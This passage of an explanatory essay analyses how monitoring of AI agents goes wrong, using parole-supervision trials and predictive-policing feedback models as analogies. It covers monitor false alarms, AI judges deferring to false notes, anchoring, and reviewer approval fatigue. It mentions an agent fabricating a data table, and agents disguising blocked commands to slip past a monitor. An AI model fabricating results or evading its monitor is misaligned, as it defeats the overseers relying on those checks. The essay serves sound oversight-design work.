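These averages somewhat overstate the effect on violations, because the intensive column covers all 14 sites and the routine column only eight. Across those eight sites, the simple averages for technical violations are 61% under intensive supervision and 43% under routine supervision. For arrests, they are 36% and 29%. Two of the other six sites also provide weak evidence, because judges and officers in Milwaukee overrode the random assignment and Marion County, Oregon, enrolled too few people.

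The pattern was clearest in Houston, where officers met people under intensive supervision about twice as often as they met the control group. In the intensive group, 81% had a technical violation, compared with 33% of the controls. Arrest rates were close, at 44% and 40%. Yet 21% of the intensive group returned to prison for technical violations, compared with 4% of the controls.

In Ventura County, California, by contrast, people under intensive supervision had about as many technical violations as the controls (70% and 73%) and significantly fewer arrests (32% and 53%). The controls already met an officer three times a month, so officers may have had fewer undetected violations to find through extra supervision.

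*Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015) reports a later trial in Philadelphia with 832 high-risk men on probation. After a year, 40.5% of those under intensive supervision had faced new charges, compared with 41.6% of the others. But in the intensive group, the share who had stopped reporting to their officer for long enough to bring an arrest warrant was 11.2 percentage points higher, and the share who had spent time in the county jails was 12.3 points higher. Closer watching therefore led some men to avoid their officers, rather than only revealing what they were already doing.

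Intensive supervision usually combines closer watching with extra rules, which give parolees more ways to violate parole. LaForest-Tucker (2024), in *Parole Supervision on the Margins*, separated the two using Pennsylvania records from 2005 to 2019. Parole interviewers were assigned to cases almost at random and differed in how many special conditions they imposed. Each additional condition, such as a curfew, raised the chance of a return to prison for a technical violation by 10% and had no detectable effect on new arrests.

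LaForest-Tucker measured the effect of watching by comparing people just above and below the risk scores at which the state increased the number of meetings. Going from one meeting every three months to one a month cut reoffending and returns to prison by around 10%, but going from one a month to two raised them by around 5%. A similar study in Washington State, which LaForest-Tucker summarises, found no effect at either of two cutoffs. The relationship between watching and recorded failures is therefore nonlinear, and some watching can help.

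Which officer a person was assigned to also affected how many minor violations they accumulated, but had little effect on arrests. LaForest-Tucker could not tell whether some officers changed people's behaviour or wrote up more of what they saw. The same ambiguity arises when an agent's flags increase after an operator changes its monitor.

### Were the extra violations real?

Most of the extra violations in these trials were probably real, since someone who fails a drug test has usually taken drugs. The trials show that closer watching can make a record worse, but not that it produces more false alarms. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but an official who read only the violation counts would have judged the intensive group much worse.

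A defender of close supervision could reply that the higher count is more accurate, because officers who look harder find misconduct that routine supervision misses. Petersilia and Turner take this possibility seriously for arrests as well, since people under intensive supervision may have committed fewer crimes but had more of them detected. In interviews at one site, participants expected officers to catch more of their violations.

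Other evidence counts against this reading. In California and Texas, Petersilia and Turner found few significant correlations between technical violations and arrests, so the violations did not predict who would commit new crimes. Hyatt and Barnes reasoned that better detection should lead to earlier arrests, but the time to first arrest was almost identical in the two groups. Neither result is decisive, because officers may send violators to prison before they commit a new crime, and a drop in crime could offset better detection, leaving the number of arrests unchanged.

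A 2011 reform in North Carolina gives a more direct test. It sharply reduced the use of prison for technical violations. Rose (2021), in *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, compared people on supervised probation with people on unsupervised probation. The share who went to prison for breaking rules in the first year fell by 5.3 percentage points, and the share with a new arrest rose by 2.0 points. About 37% of the people the reform spared from prison were therefore arrested instead, roughly 10 points above the average arrest rate.

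The violations predicted reoffending, but only weakly. Prison for breaking the rules missed 94% of the people who would reoffend and imprisoned 6% of those who would not. Unpaid fees were a poor sign of future crime, while drug use and missed reports were better ones. Among Black probationers whom the reform spared from prison, 31% had a new arrest, compared with 56% of the other probationers it spared, so the same violations were much weaker evidence that Black probationers would reoffend.

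Closer supervision can also reduce crime while increasing violations. *The Effects of Intensive Post-Release Correctional Supervision on Recidivism* (2021) found both effects among 1,818 released prisoners when Minnesota changed its criteria for intensive supervision in 2018. *From Custody to Community* (Gehrsitz, Grant and McIntyre, 2026) compared supervision after short sentences with no supervision in England and Wales. Supervision lowered reoffending by 15% in the first four weeks, partly because officers sent some people back to prison, and by 5.5% after three years, long after those brief returns had ended.

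For AI agents, both readings can be true of the same monitor. Anthropic's first filter catches more real overeager actions than the full check, but it also raises many more false alarms. If 200 actions are checked a day and one in a thousand is harmful, using the filter alone would catch one more harmful action about every 48 days and raise about 16 more false alarms every day. That is nearly 800 extra false alarms for each extra catch. The extra false alarms could be worthwhile if the harmful action would destroy a company's data and a false alarm causes a delay of a few seconds. They are much harder to justify if each one also lowers the agent's standing.

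### When a stricter regime catches less

Some systems respond to repeated flags by handing decisions to a person. Claude Code does this after several blocks in a row, and the ferry company does it when an agent's score falls below 75. A person may catch less than the monitor did, so this may not be the strictest option.

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, each tester worked in a purpose-built coding environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester chose. Testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated monitor stopped 89%. The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the monitor let through, so they would have added little as a second check behind it.

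Testers also got worse over time, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. This decline is called approval fatigue. People who approve many harmless requests stop examining each one closely. The practitioners' study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals can reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. People look harder at other kinds of request. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

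The study has important limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Each session contained a single planted command. Anthropic also sells the monitor that performed better. Unlike the test sessions, a real fallback begins after several blocks, which gives the user a reason to be suspicious. Anthropic warns that the monitor does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

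People did much better in two smaller experiments.

| Study and condition | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1 in a session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt explaining the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

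Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people without a software background on a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. 88% accepted a call to the airport that they had not requested, but only 21% accepted a public post about their trip, so some of their approvals may have been choices rather than lapses. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. The best prompt restated the user's original restriction and explained how earlier steps had led to the pending action. It roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds. A plain log of the same facts did nearly as well, and the difference could be due to chance.

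In both experiments, sessions were short and bad requests were common, which probably kept people alert. A developer supervising a coding agent sees long runs of harmless commands. Although the 13.6% figure should not be treated as a fixed property of human reviewers, it comes from conditions closer to the developer's in this respect.

More prompts can therefore make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When all 125 deliberately difficult actions went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of the actions were sent. The result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, and Turan did not measure real reviewers.

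Users may also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and some users did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An operator who responds to flags by adding prompts could end up with fewer real checks than before.

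Weaker detection also makes the agent's standing less reliable. If human approvals count as clean actions, a tired reviewer will restore a harmful agent's standing almost as readily as a harmless one's. At the 5% detection rate that Anthropic measured late in sessions, a reviewer would have about a 60% chance of approving ten harmful actions in a row, if each decision were independent.

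## How a record of past flags sways the next verdict

A poor record can lead to more flags even if the operator checks no more actions than before and leaves the monitor's settings alone. This can happen whenever the monitor, or the person who reviews its flags, can see the record. But hiding the record often withholds useful information from them.

### What a record can properly add

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

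odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears with harmful actions than with acceptable ones. The ratio is 160 for a flag from the monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a flag raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to 160:999, which is equivalent to the 14% precision calculated earlier.

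An agent's record should be included in the starting odds of harm, before the evidence from a new flag is considered. If audits show that agents with a poor record perform harmful actions five times as often as the average agent, their starting odds are 1 to 199. The same flag then raises the probability of harm to 45%, so an operator who ignored the record would underestimate the danger.

A user's history can also clear them of suspicion. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests AI agents on moderation cases in which the right decision depends on the user's earlier posts. In one, an ordinary request for advice becomes harmful once the user's comments reveal an ongoing bankruptcy. In another, a pattern of posts looks like spam but is legitimate promotion of an open-source project.

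A list of unconfirmed flags is weaker evidence than a list of confirmed misdeeds. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were for safe runs.

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, raise a more basic doubt about how strongly a record supports guilt in a particular case. Suppose that people with a burglary conviction make up 1% of an area's population and commit 80% of its burglaries. A conviction then seems to multiply the odds of guilt by about 80. Di Bello and his co-authors argue that this ratio applies only to the general claim that the person commits burglaries at some point. Burglaries differ in place, time and method, and nobody knows what share of burglaries like this one previous offenders commit. The three object less to using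 records in bail decisions, where a court estimates the risk of any future offence.

Their argument fits agent monitoring only in part. A court has to work out who broke into the house, whereas a monitor has to decide whether a known agent's command was harmful. The warning about averages still applies. If all of an agent's flags came from web requests, they are weak evidence of whether it should delete a branch, but a better guide to how often the operator should check the agent next week.

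### Counting the record twice

An error arises when a verdict that already reflects an agent's record is added to that record as new evidence. Suppose a monitor flags any action with an estimated probability of harm above 10%, and an agent issues a command whose details have a likelihood ratio of 30. For an average agent, the odds of harm are 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%, so the monitor doesn't flag the command. For an agent with the poor record described above, the odds are 30 to 199, a probability of about 13%, so the monitor flags it.

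Both verdicts are reasonable, but lowering the second agent's standing because of the flag is a mistake. Both agents ran the same command, so it is equally strong evidence about each of them, yet only the second loses points. That agent was flagged because of its old record, which the flag then makes worse.

The next flag needs even less evidence. A command needs a likelihood ratio of 111 to cross the 10% line if it comes from an average agent, and 22 if it comes from the agent with the poor record. If the new flag leads the monitor to treat that agent as ten times as risky as average, a ratio of 11 will be enough. A human reviewer can then count the record again. If the reviewer takes the monitor's 13% as a judgement of the command alone and multiplies the odds by five for the poor record, the probability rises to 43%.

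To avoid this, the operator should update an agent's standing using only the evidence in the action itself. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes a reputation system that tries to do this for language models that negotiate with one another repeatedly. Each model reads the public transcript and counts what the others did. It is told to count each distinct event once and to ignore its earlier trust in them. Ordinary code then calculates the scores. But the model still receives its current trust scores along with the transcript, so the design relies on its ability to disregard them.

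### Judges that defer to a false report

An earlier verdict tends to sway language models even when they can check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges, models that decide whether another model completed its task. Each judge received the full log of an agent's run, plus tools to query the database, run code or inspect the files the agent left behind. The runs came from five datasets covering databases, file handling, web research, terminal commands and software repairs.

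Each judge assessed a run three times, and its verdict was the majority result. It then assessed the run three more times with one sentence added to its instructions. That sentence stated, without evidence, that a domain expert had already screened the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy when notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy when notes contradict every verdict |
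|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Brown and colleagues report that the notes reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts, which is close to the overall figure for Opus. Rates on individual datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on databases (36 of 47 verdicts). Opus was the most accurate judge without the notes but the least accurate when they contradicted its correct verdicts, so general ability did not protect against the effect. Sonnet had also produced the software repair runs, so its low rate there may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

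A panel of three models then compared the judges' investigations with and without the note and sorted the harmful reversals into three types:

- **Over-trust.** The judge reaches the right conclusion and then gives way. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in a database, but failed the run anyway and wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment".
- **Hallucination.** The judge invents a reason. One confirmed that nine files were in the correct folders, then supposed that a checker would look in some other directory.
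- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops too soon. Told that a data analysis was complete, one judge made 11 tool calls and accepted a 12-row table that the agent had made up. Without the note it had made 30 calls and discovered that the agent never touched some 240,000 real records.

Over-trust made up 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, while the smaller models' errors were spread more evenly. Telling a judge to investigate more may not help, since the Claude judges were swayed slightly more often in assessments where they took more steps. However, nobody assigned the number of steps, so difficult runs could explain both the extra steps and the swayed verdicts.

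On four of the five datasets, notes that reported failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that reported success. The rates were 61% and 34% on databases, 50% and 18% on files, 53% and 14% on web research, and 28% and 5% on terminal tasks. On software repairs the pattern reversed, at 21% and 36%. If monitors behave similarly, a bad record is more likely to cause a false alarm than a good record is to make a monitor miss real harm.

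The wording and supposed source of a note also affected verdicts. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which kinds of error a failed run contained. When a note attributed every listed kind to the run, Sonnet marked 80% of the kinds it had previously left blank if the note cited a domain expert, 54% if it cited an automated checker and 38% if it cited an earlier AI judge. A standing score comes from software, so it may sway a monitor less than an expert's opinion would. In the main experiment, even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the run overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident note.

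Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. They also counted helpful reversals, in which the note contradicted a wrong verdict and the judge corrected it.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
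| Second pass that audits verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction worked best and added almost no overhead, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. About a third of all helpful reversals across the four judges came from a real check that the judge had skipped the first time. Sonnet was initially right about three times in four, so the instruction would still prevent roughly two errors for each correction it lost. Brown and colleagues treat these reductions as optimistic because the instruction's designers knew what kind of misleading note to expect.

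### Earlier scores, answers and cases

A prior score can sway an AI judge even when the prompt doesn't attribute it to an expert. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some trials, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly drawn low "prior score". Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average in those trials. The share of texts that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 points for GPT-4.1. The effect was smallest for code review, the task most similar to monitoring a coding agent.

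Psychologists call this anchoring, and it affects people too. In a classic experiment that Kapetanovic and colleagues recount, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They estimated 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. An agent's score can sway a person in the same way if it is on the screen while they review flags.

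Anchoring could also weaken appeals. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified under a compliance policy. It corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the old, wrong label. On messages that the older model had classified correctly, adding a false label changed 10% of GPT-4.1's correct verdicts to match that label. A warning to ignore such information prevented the average loss of accuracy on those messages, but did not reduce the effect in a test with numerical grades.

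A monitor that judges many actions in one conversation builds up a record of past verdicts even if it never sees a score. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals after a run of earlier answers that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". On average, verdicts moved about five percentage points towards the more common earlier answer. Negative histories had about 1.5 times as much effect as positive ones, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Verdicts moved about twice as much on questions where the model was already unsure as on the rest. Code review showed the largest effect, unlike in the grading experiment. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item.

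Some systems look up similar past cases before they decide a new one. Yao, Yang and colleagues tested this with refund and claims policies in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (2026). In one example, a customer asks for a refund on a game after an update removed an advertised feature. When the record showed that three similar requests had been denied, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to approvals, it approved the refund all six times.

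Across 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, the same change raised approvals by 42 points. In a later run on the same requests, the effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request but only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A monitor is therefore most likely to repeat a mistaken flag when it retrieves that flag for an almost identical action. If the ferry company's monitor consulted past cases, its mistaken block of last week's branch deletion could easily lead it to block this week's.

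Yao and colleagues also tried having a model decide each stored case again before the system used it. To test this, they reversed a quarter of the stored decisions, choosing the cases the system was most likely to retrieve. The reversals moved new decisions 40 points in the wrong direction. Re-deciding the stored cases reduced the shift to between 5 and 10 points, but the method missed its planned target on another measure because the checking models also made errors.

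The experiment closest to testing a standing score comes from financial monitoring. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transfers. They gave its AI judge identical evidence with a risk score of either 0.10 or 0.90. On real transactions, whose features are anonymous and hard to interpret, four models followed the score every time. This was partly because the system's prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score. Under a neutral prompt, the effect ranged from 100 points for one model to zero for another, which never flagged anything.

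Clear evidence reduced the score's influence on the stronger models. When the researchers wrote out the facts of each case in plain language, the score moved the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B by 15 points under the system's prompt, though it still moved those of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 96 points. Relying on a score is reasonable when no other evidence is readable. A monitor that cannot see the planning ticket behind a deletion is in a similar position, so it may rely heavily on the agent's standing if that is visible.

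None of these experiments gave a monitor an agent's actual standing and measured how many more false alarms followed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes close, finding that models detected less deception by another model when instructed to trust it more. But that trust came from an instruction, not a record, and the experiment measured missed deception, not false alarms. The evidence that standing can bias a monitor is therefore strong but indirect, and the size of the bias in a working system is unknown.

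### Judging the action before seeing the record

In blind-first judging, the monitor assesses an action without seeing the agent's standing. Software then combines the verdict with the record, so the record counts only once. Clinical trials have a similar safeguard. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) points out that researchers decide before a trial what the people assessing outcomes may know, while reports of evaluations by AI judges often omit what the judge was shown.

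Chaughule and colleagues tested a blind-first version of their Bitcoin system. They removed every score from the judge's prompt, ran a fixed rule on wallet scores separately, and sent cases where the two disagreed to a person. Removing the scores did not make the judge reliable. Llama 8B flagged every transaction. Even without seeing the scores, Qwen2.5 14B flagged 72% of lawful transactions with high scores and 37% of lawful ones with low scores.

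The scores had leaked through the evidence because another AI agent had collected it with the scores in view and had investigated high-scoring transactions differently. Clues such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigation ran out of steps predicted the hidden score band much better than chance. The same could happen with an agent's standing. If low standing brings extra checks and fewer tools, a monitor could infer it from a log full of approval requests, even with the score itself removed. Blinding has to cover how the evidence is collected and laid out, as well as the score.

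It also created more work for reviewers. The share of lawful transactions that reached a person rose from 50% to 100% with Llama and from 57% to 73% with Qwen. In return, all the illicit transactions reached a person, compared with 35–45% before, but the sample had only eight.

Hiding all of an agent's earlier actions from a monitor would go too far, because some harm is visible only across several steps. Extra context does not necessarily help, though. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a judge that also saw the three previous steps caught 22 of 38 harmful runs, up from 20 without them, but wrongly flagged 16 of 34 safe runs, up from 13. These differences are too small to show whether the added context helps overall. A sensible compromise is to show the monitor the agent's earlier actions but withhold earlier monitors' verdicts on them.

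Past cases can sway the next verdict even without their recorded decisions. When Yao and colleagues removed those decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. This may be because a borderline request looks weaker beside clearly valid ones. Operators would therefore need to test the effects of case facts and recorded verdicts separately.

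### Three flags for one mistake

A standing score can count the same mistake several times even if the monitor never sees the score. Suppose the ferry company's monitor blocks the branch deletion and the agent tries twice more. The monitor still has no access to the ticket, so it will probably block those attempts too, and the agent will lose 30 points in total. The three flags come from one misunderstanding, so they amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

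The 1-in-16-million chance of three false alarms in a row at a 0.4% rate holds only if they are independent, and retries of the same action are not. When Temkit put the same question to a model ten times in fresh conversations, 95.9% of the answers matched the majority. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which AI judges' agreement with their own earlier verdicts exceeded 0.95 even though the judges were systematically biased. If a monitor repeats a false alarm 95% of the time, the chance that a harmless action leads to three in a row is

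0.004 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 1 in 277

If it always retried blocked actions unchanged, an agent with 1,000 harmless checked actions a week would then reach a limit of three consecutive blocks, like the one in Anthropic's Claude Code, three or four times a week. Real agents often change their approach after a block, so the true figure is lower.

The effect on the odds is just as large. If software treats three flags from the monitor with a likelihood ratio of 160 as independent, it multiplies the odds of harm by about 4.1 million and calculates a 99.98% probability that the action is harmful. But if the monitor always repeats a correct flag and repeats a false one 95% of the time, each repetition multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. The probability of harm is then 14% after one flag and 15% after three.

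If twenty copies of an agent run the same clean-up job, one fact missing from the monitor's instructions can lower the standing of all twenty, and the operator may mistake this for widespread misconduct. A monitor built on a different model gives a more independent second opinion. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites research on code quality in which different AI judges agreed only moderately, with coefficients of 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A second monitor can therefore catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it will also make others.

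Treating a group of retries as one flag can obscure persistence, which can be a warning sign. An agent that disguises a blocked command to get it past the monitor is more worrying than one that resubmits it unchanged. An operator could record the agent's response to the refusal separately from the verdict on the original action.

*RATION* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's next call and asks the agent to reconsider when its activity exceeds a limit on normal behaviour. The system then raises the limit to 1.5 times its previous value, so that the same level of activity does not keep interrupting the work. Each flag therefore makes later ones less likely, which gives this part of the system a negative loop gain. After three interventions, the limit is about 3.4 times its original value, which also gives a misbehaving agent more room, although the system's explicit prohibitions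 still apply.

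## What happens when reviewers go where flags were found before

Some monitors are too expensive to run on every action, and people can read only a fraction of what a company's agents do. An obvious rule is to review the agents with the most past flags more often. Because the total amount of review is limited, more flags on one agent then mean less review for the others. Police forces face the same problem when they assign patrols, and researchers have worked out what happens when the records that guide the patrols come from the patrols themselves.

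### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a commercial crime-forecasting method on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without police data, they built a synthetic population with the city's demographics and combined it with a national health survey that asks about drug use. By this estimate, the rate of drug use was roughly uniform across the city. But in police records, two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

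Lum and Isaac then applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold forecasts to police forces, to the Oakland records for every day of 2011. PredPol adapted its method from models of earthquakes and aftershocks. For each square r on a map, it estimates the crime rate at time t as

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the square's past recorded crimes, which happened at times t_i. Each crime raises the forecast by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ is the expected number of further crimes it triggers under the model. The squares with the highest forecasts get extra patrols the next day. In Oakland, Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

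So far the simulation contained no feedback, because the extra patrols did not change the records. Lum and Isaac added feedback by assuming that patrols increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent them, and by feeding the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with steadily higher confidence that most crime was in the squares it had already targeted.

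The second result therefore shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but not how much they find in practice. The Markup (2021) adds that the study used no predictions that PredPol had actually issued. Another common objection was that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the wording.

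How a record is produced matters more than its label. Burglary victims usually have a reason to call the police, but few people report their own drug use, so records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers look. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the point that the method suits earthquakes better because seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

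### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the process to a model simple enough to solve. A city has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
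2. The officer visits the area of that colour and finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Crimes in the area that the officer did not visit leave no trace.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should end up dividing visits equally between them. But in the model, the long-run share of visits to A is drawn at random from a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The density at a share x is proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1). With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The shared crime rate affects only how quickly the urn fills.

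If the rates differ at all, the officer eventually visits only the area with the higher rate. For example, with a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, B has 52% of the crime but in the long run gets all of the visits.

That theorem gives the end state but not how long it takes to get there, which can be extremely long. If we ignore chance, the number of black balls grows in proportion to the number of red balls raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two crime rates. Starting from ten balls of each colour, B's share would need about 13,400 visits to rise from 50% to 60%, or 37 years of daily visits. For the share to reach 90%, the number of red balls would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. So when two areas have nearly equal rates, early luck matters much more in practice than which area eventually dominates.

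A larger difference has faster effects. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's figures for the two regions of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. The urn started with 609 and 379 balls, and the estimated rates of drug use were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. An officer whose time was divided in proportion to those rates would spend 56.7% of it in the first region. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of time spent there instead converged to 100%. The same happened when they replaced the second region with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 a day. The correct share for the first region was then 61%.

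### What independent reports change

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues gave these reports a weight w_r and gave the officer's own discoveries the remaining weight, w_d = 1 − w_r. Reports from both areas now add balls every day. If B has the higher rate of discovered crime, the long-run share of visits to A becomes

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ\*κ )

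where λ\* is A's share of all reports and

κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / (w_d(d_B − d_A))

Here r is the rate at which residents report crimes, and d is the rate at which the officer discovers them. When κ is large, reports outweigh the difference in discoveries, and x is close to the correct share, λ\*.

For Oakland's two busiest regions, if reports and discoveries both match the estimated rates of drug use, the formula gives these results:

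| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of visits to the busier region |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

Even a few reports prevent complete concentration, because they keep adding balls for the neglected region. Some error remains because the officer's discoveries still add extra balls for the region that gets more visits. At equal weights the error is about three percentage points, so a good independent source removes most of the problem in this model.

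Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm 300 times over a year, and its forecasts varied widely from run to run. It still appeared prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reports.

Reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation based on Bogotá whose forecasts used only crimes reported by victims. The forecasts placed fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the actual crime rate. An operator that relied on user complaints could similarly overlook an agent whose users rarely complain.

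### Two identical agents

The same setup can be applied to AI agents, with two harmless copies of one agent in place of the two areas. One copy has three past flags and the other has one, all false alarms. Their operator has capacity for 1,000 checks a day, and software chooses which agent to check each time with a probability proportional to its past flags. The monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable actions, so the two agents together produce about four false alarms a day.

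The first agent's eventual share of the checks follows a Beta(3, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 75%. The probability that this share ends up below x is x³, so the share has a 27% chance of exceeding 90% and a 12.5% chance of ending below half.

The next false alarm has a 75% chance of falling on the first agent, which would raise its share of the flags to 80%. Otherwise its share drops to 60%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 75%, so the initial gap in shares does not grow on average, but nothing closes it either. If the share stays at 75% for a year, the agents will have about 1,100 and 370 flags. The monitor will have flagged 0.4% of the checked actions of each agent, but the totals will look like overwhelming evidence that the first is three times as bad.

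The total number of false alarms does not change, because the number of checks is fixed. After an extra flag on one agent, reviewers check that agent more and the other less, so the other receives fewer flags. A chart of flags across the whole company would therefore look normal even as one agent received most of them.

Early flags matter most because each new one changes the proportions less than the one before. If the agents had started with 30 and 10 flags, the first agent's average share would again be 75%, but the chance of its share exceeding 90% would be only 0.4%. Luck therefore affects new agents most, because their records are short. An agent that started with no flags would never be checked under this rule, so the operator would have to start every agent with at least one fictitious flag.

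Deleting old flags to limit the effect of past mistakes can make matters worse. Suppose two identical agents have ten flags each, and for every new flag the software deletes a randomly chosen old one. The record stays at 20 flags, so chance keeps changing each agent's share of them. After about 270 more flags, on average, one agent will have none left, and the monitor will never check it again.

Agents with different jobs can have false-alarm rates much further apart than 10% and 11%. The monitor might wrongly flag 1% of actions by an agent that often deletes files and 0.4% of actions by one that only writes documentation. If both started with ten flags, and again leaving chance aside, the first agent would be getting 90% of the checks after about 46 days, even though neither had done anything harmful.

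A strict ranking concentrates checks faster than a lottery does. An operator that always checked the agent with the most flags would give the three-flag agent every check from the first day. Semsar and colleagues describe a policing simulation by Chapman and colleagues that sent officers to the ten highest-ranked regions. Hotspots formed even in data where crime occurred at random across the map, but none formed once Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues object that some concentration is unavoidable with officers for only ten regions, so this scarcity may explain part of the result.

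### How real monitoring differs from the urn

The urn model assumes a fixed amount of review, but automated monitors often have no fixed amount. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, sends every action of certain risky types to its monitor, so flags on one agent do not reduce the checks on another. When the amount of review is not fixed, watching one agent more closely adds to the total number of flags.

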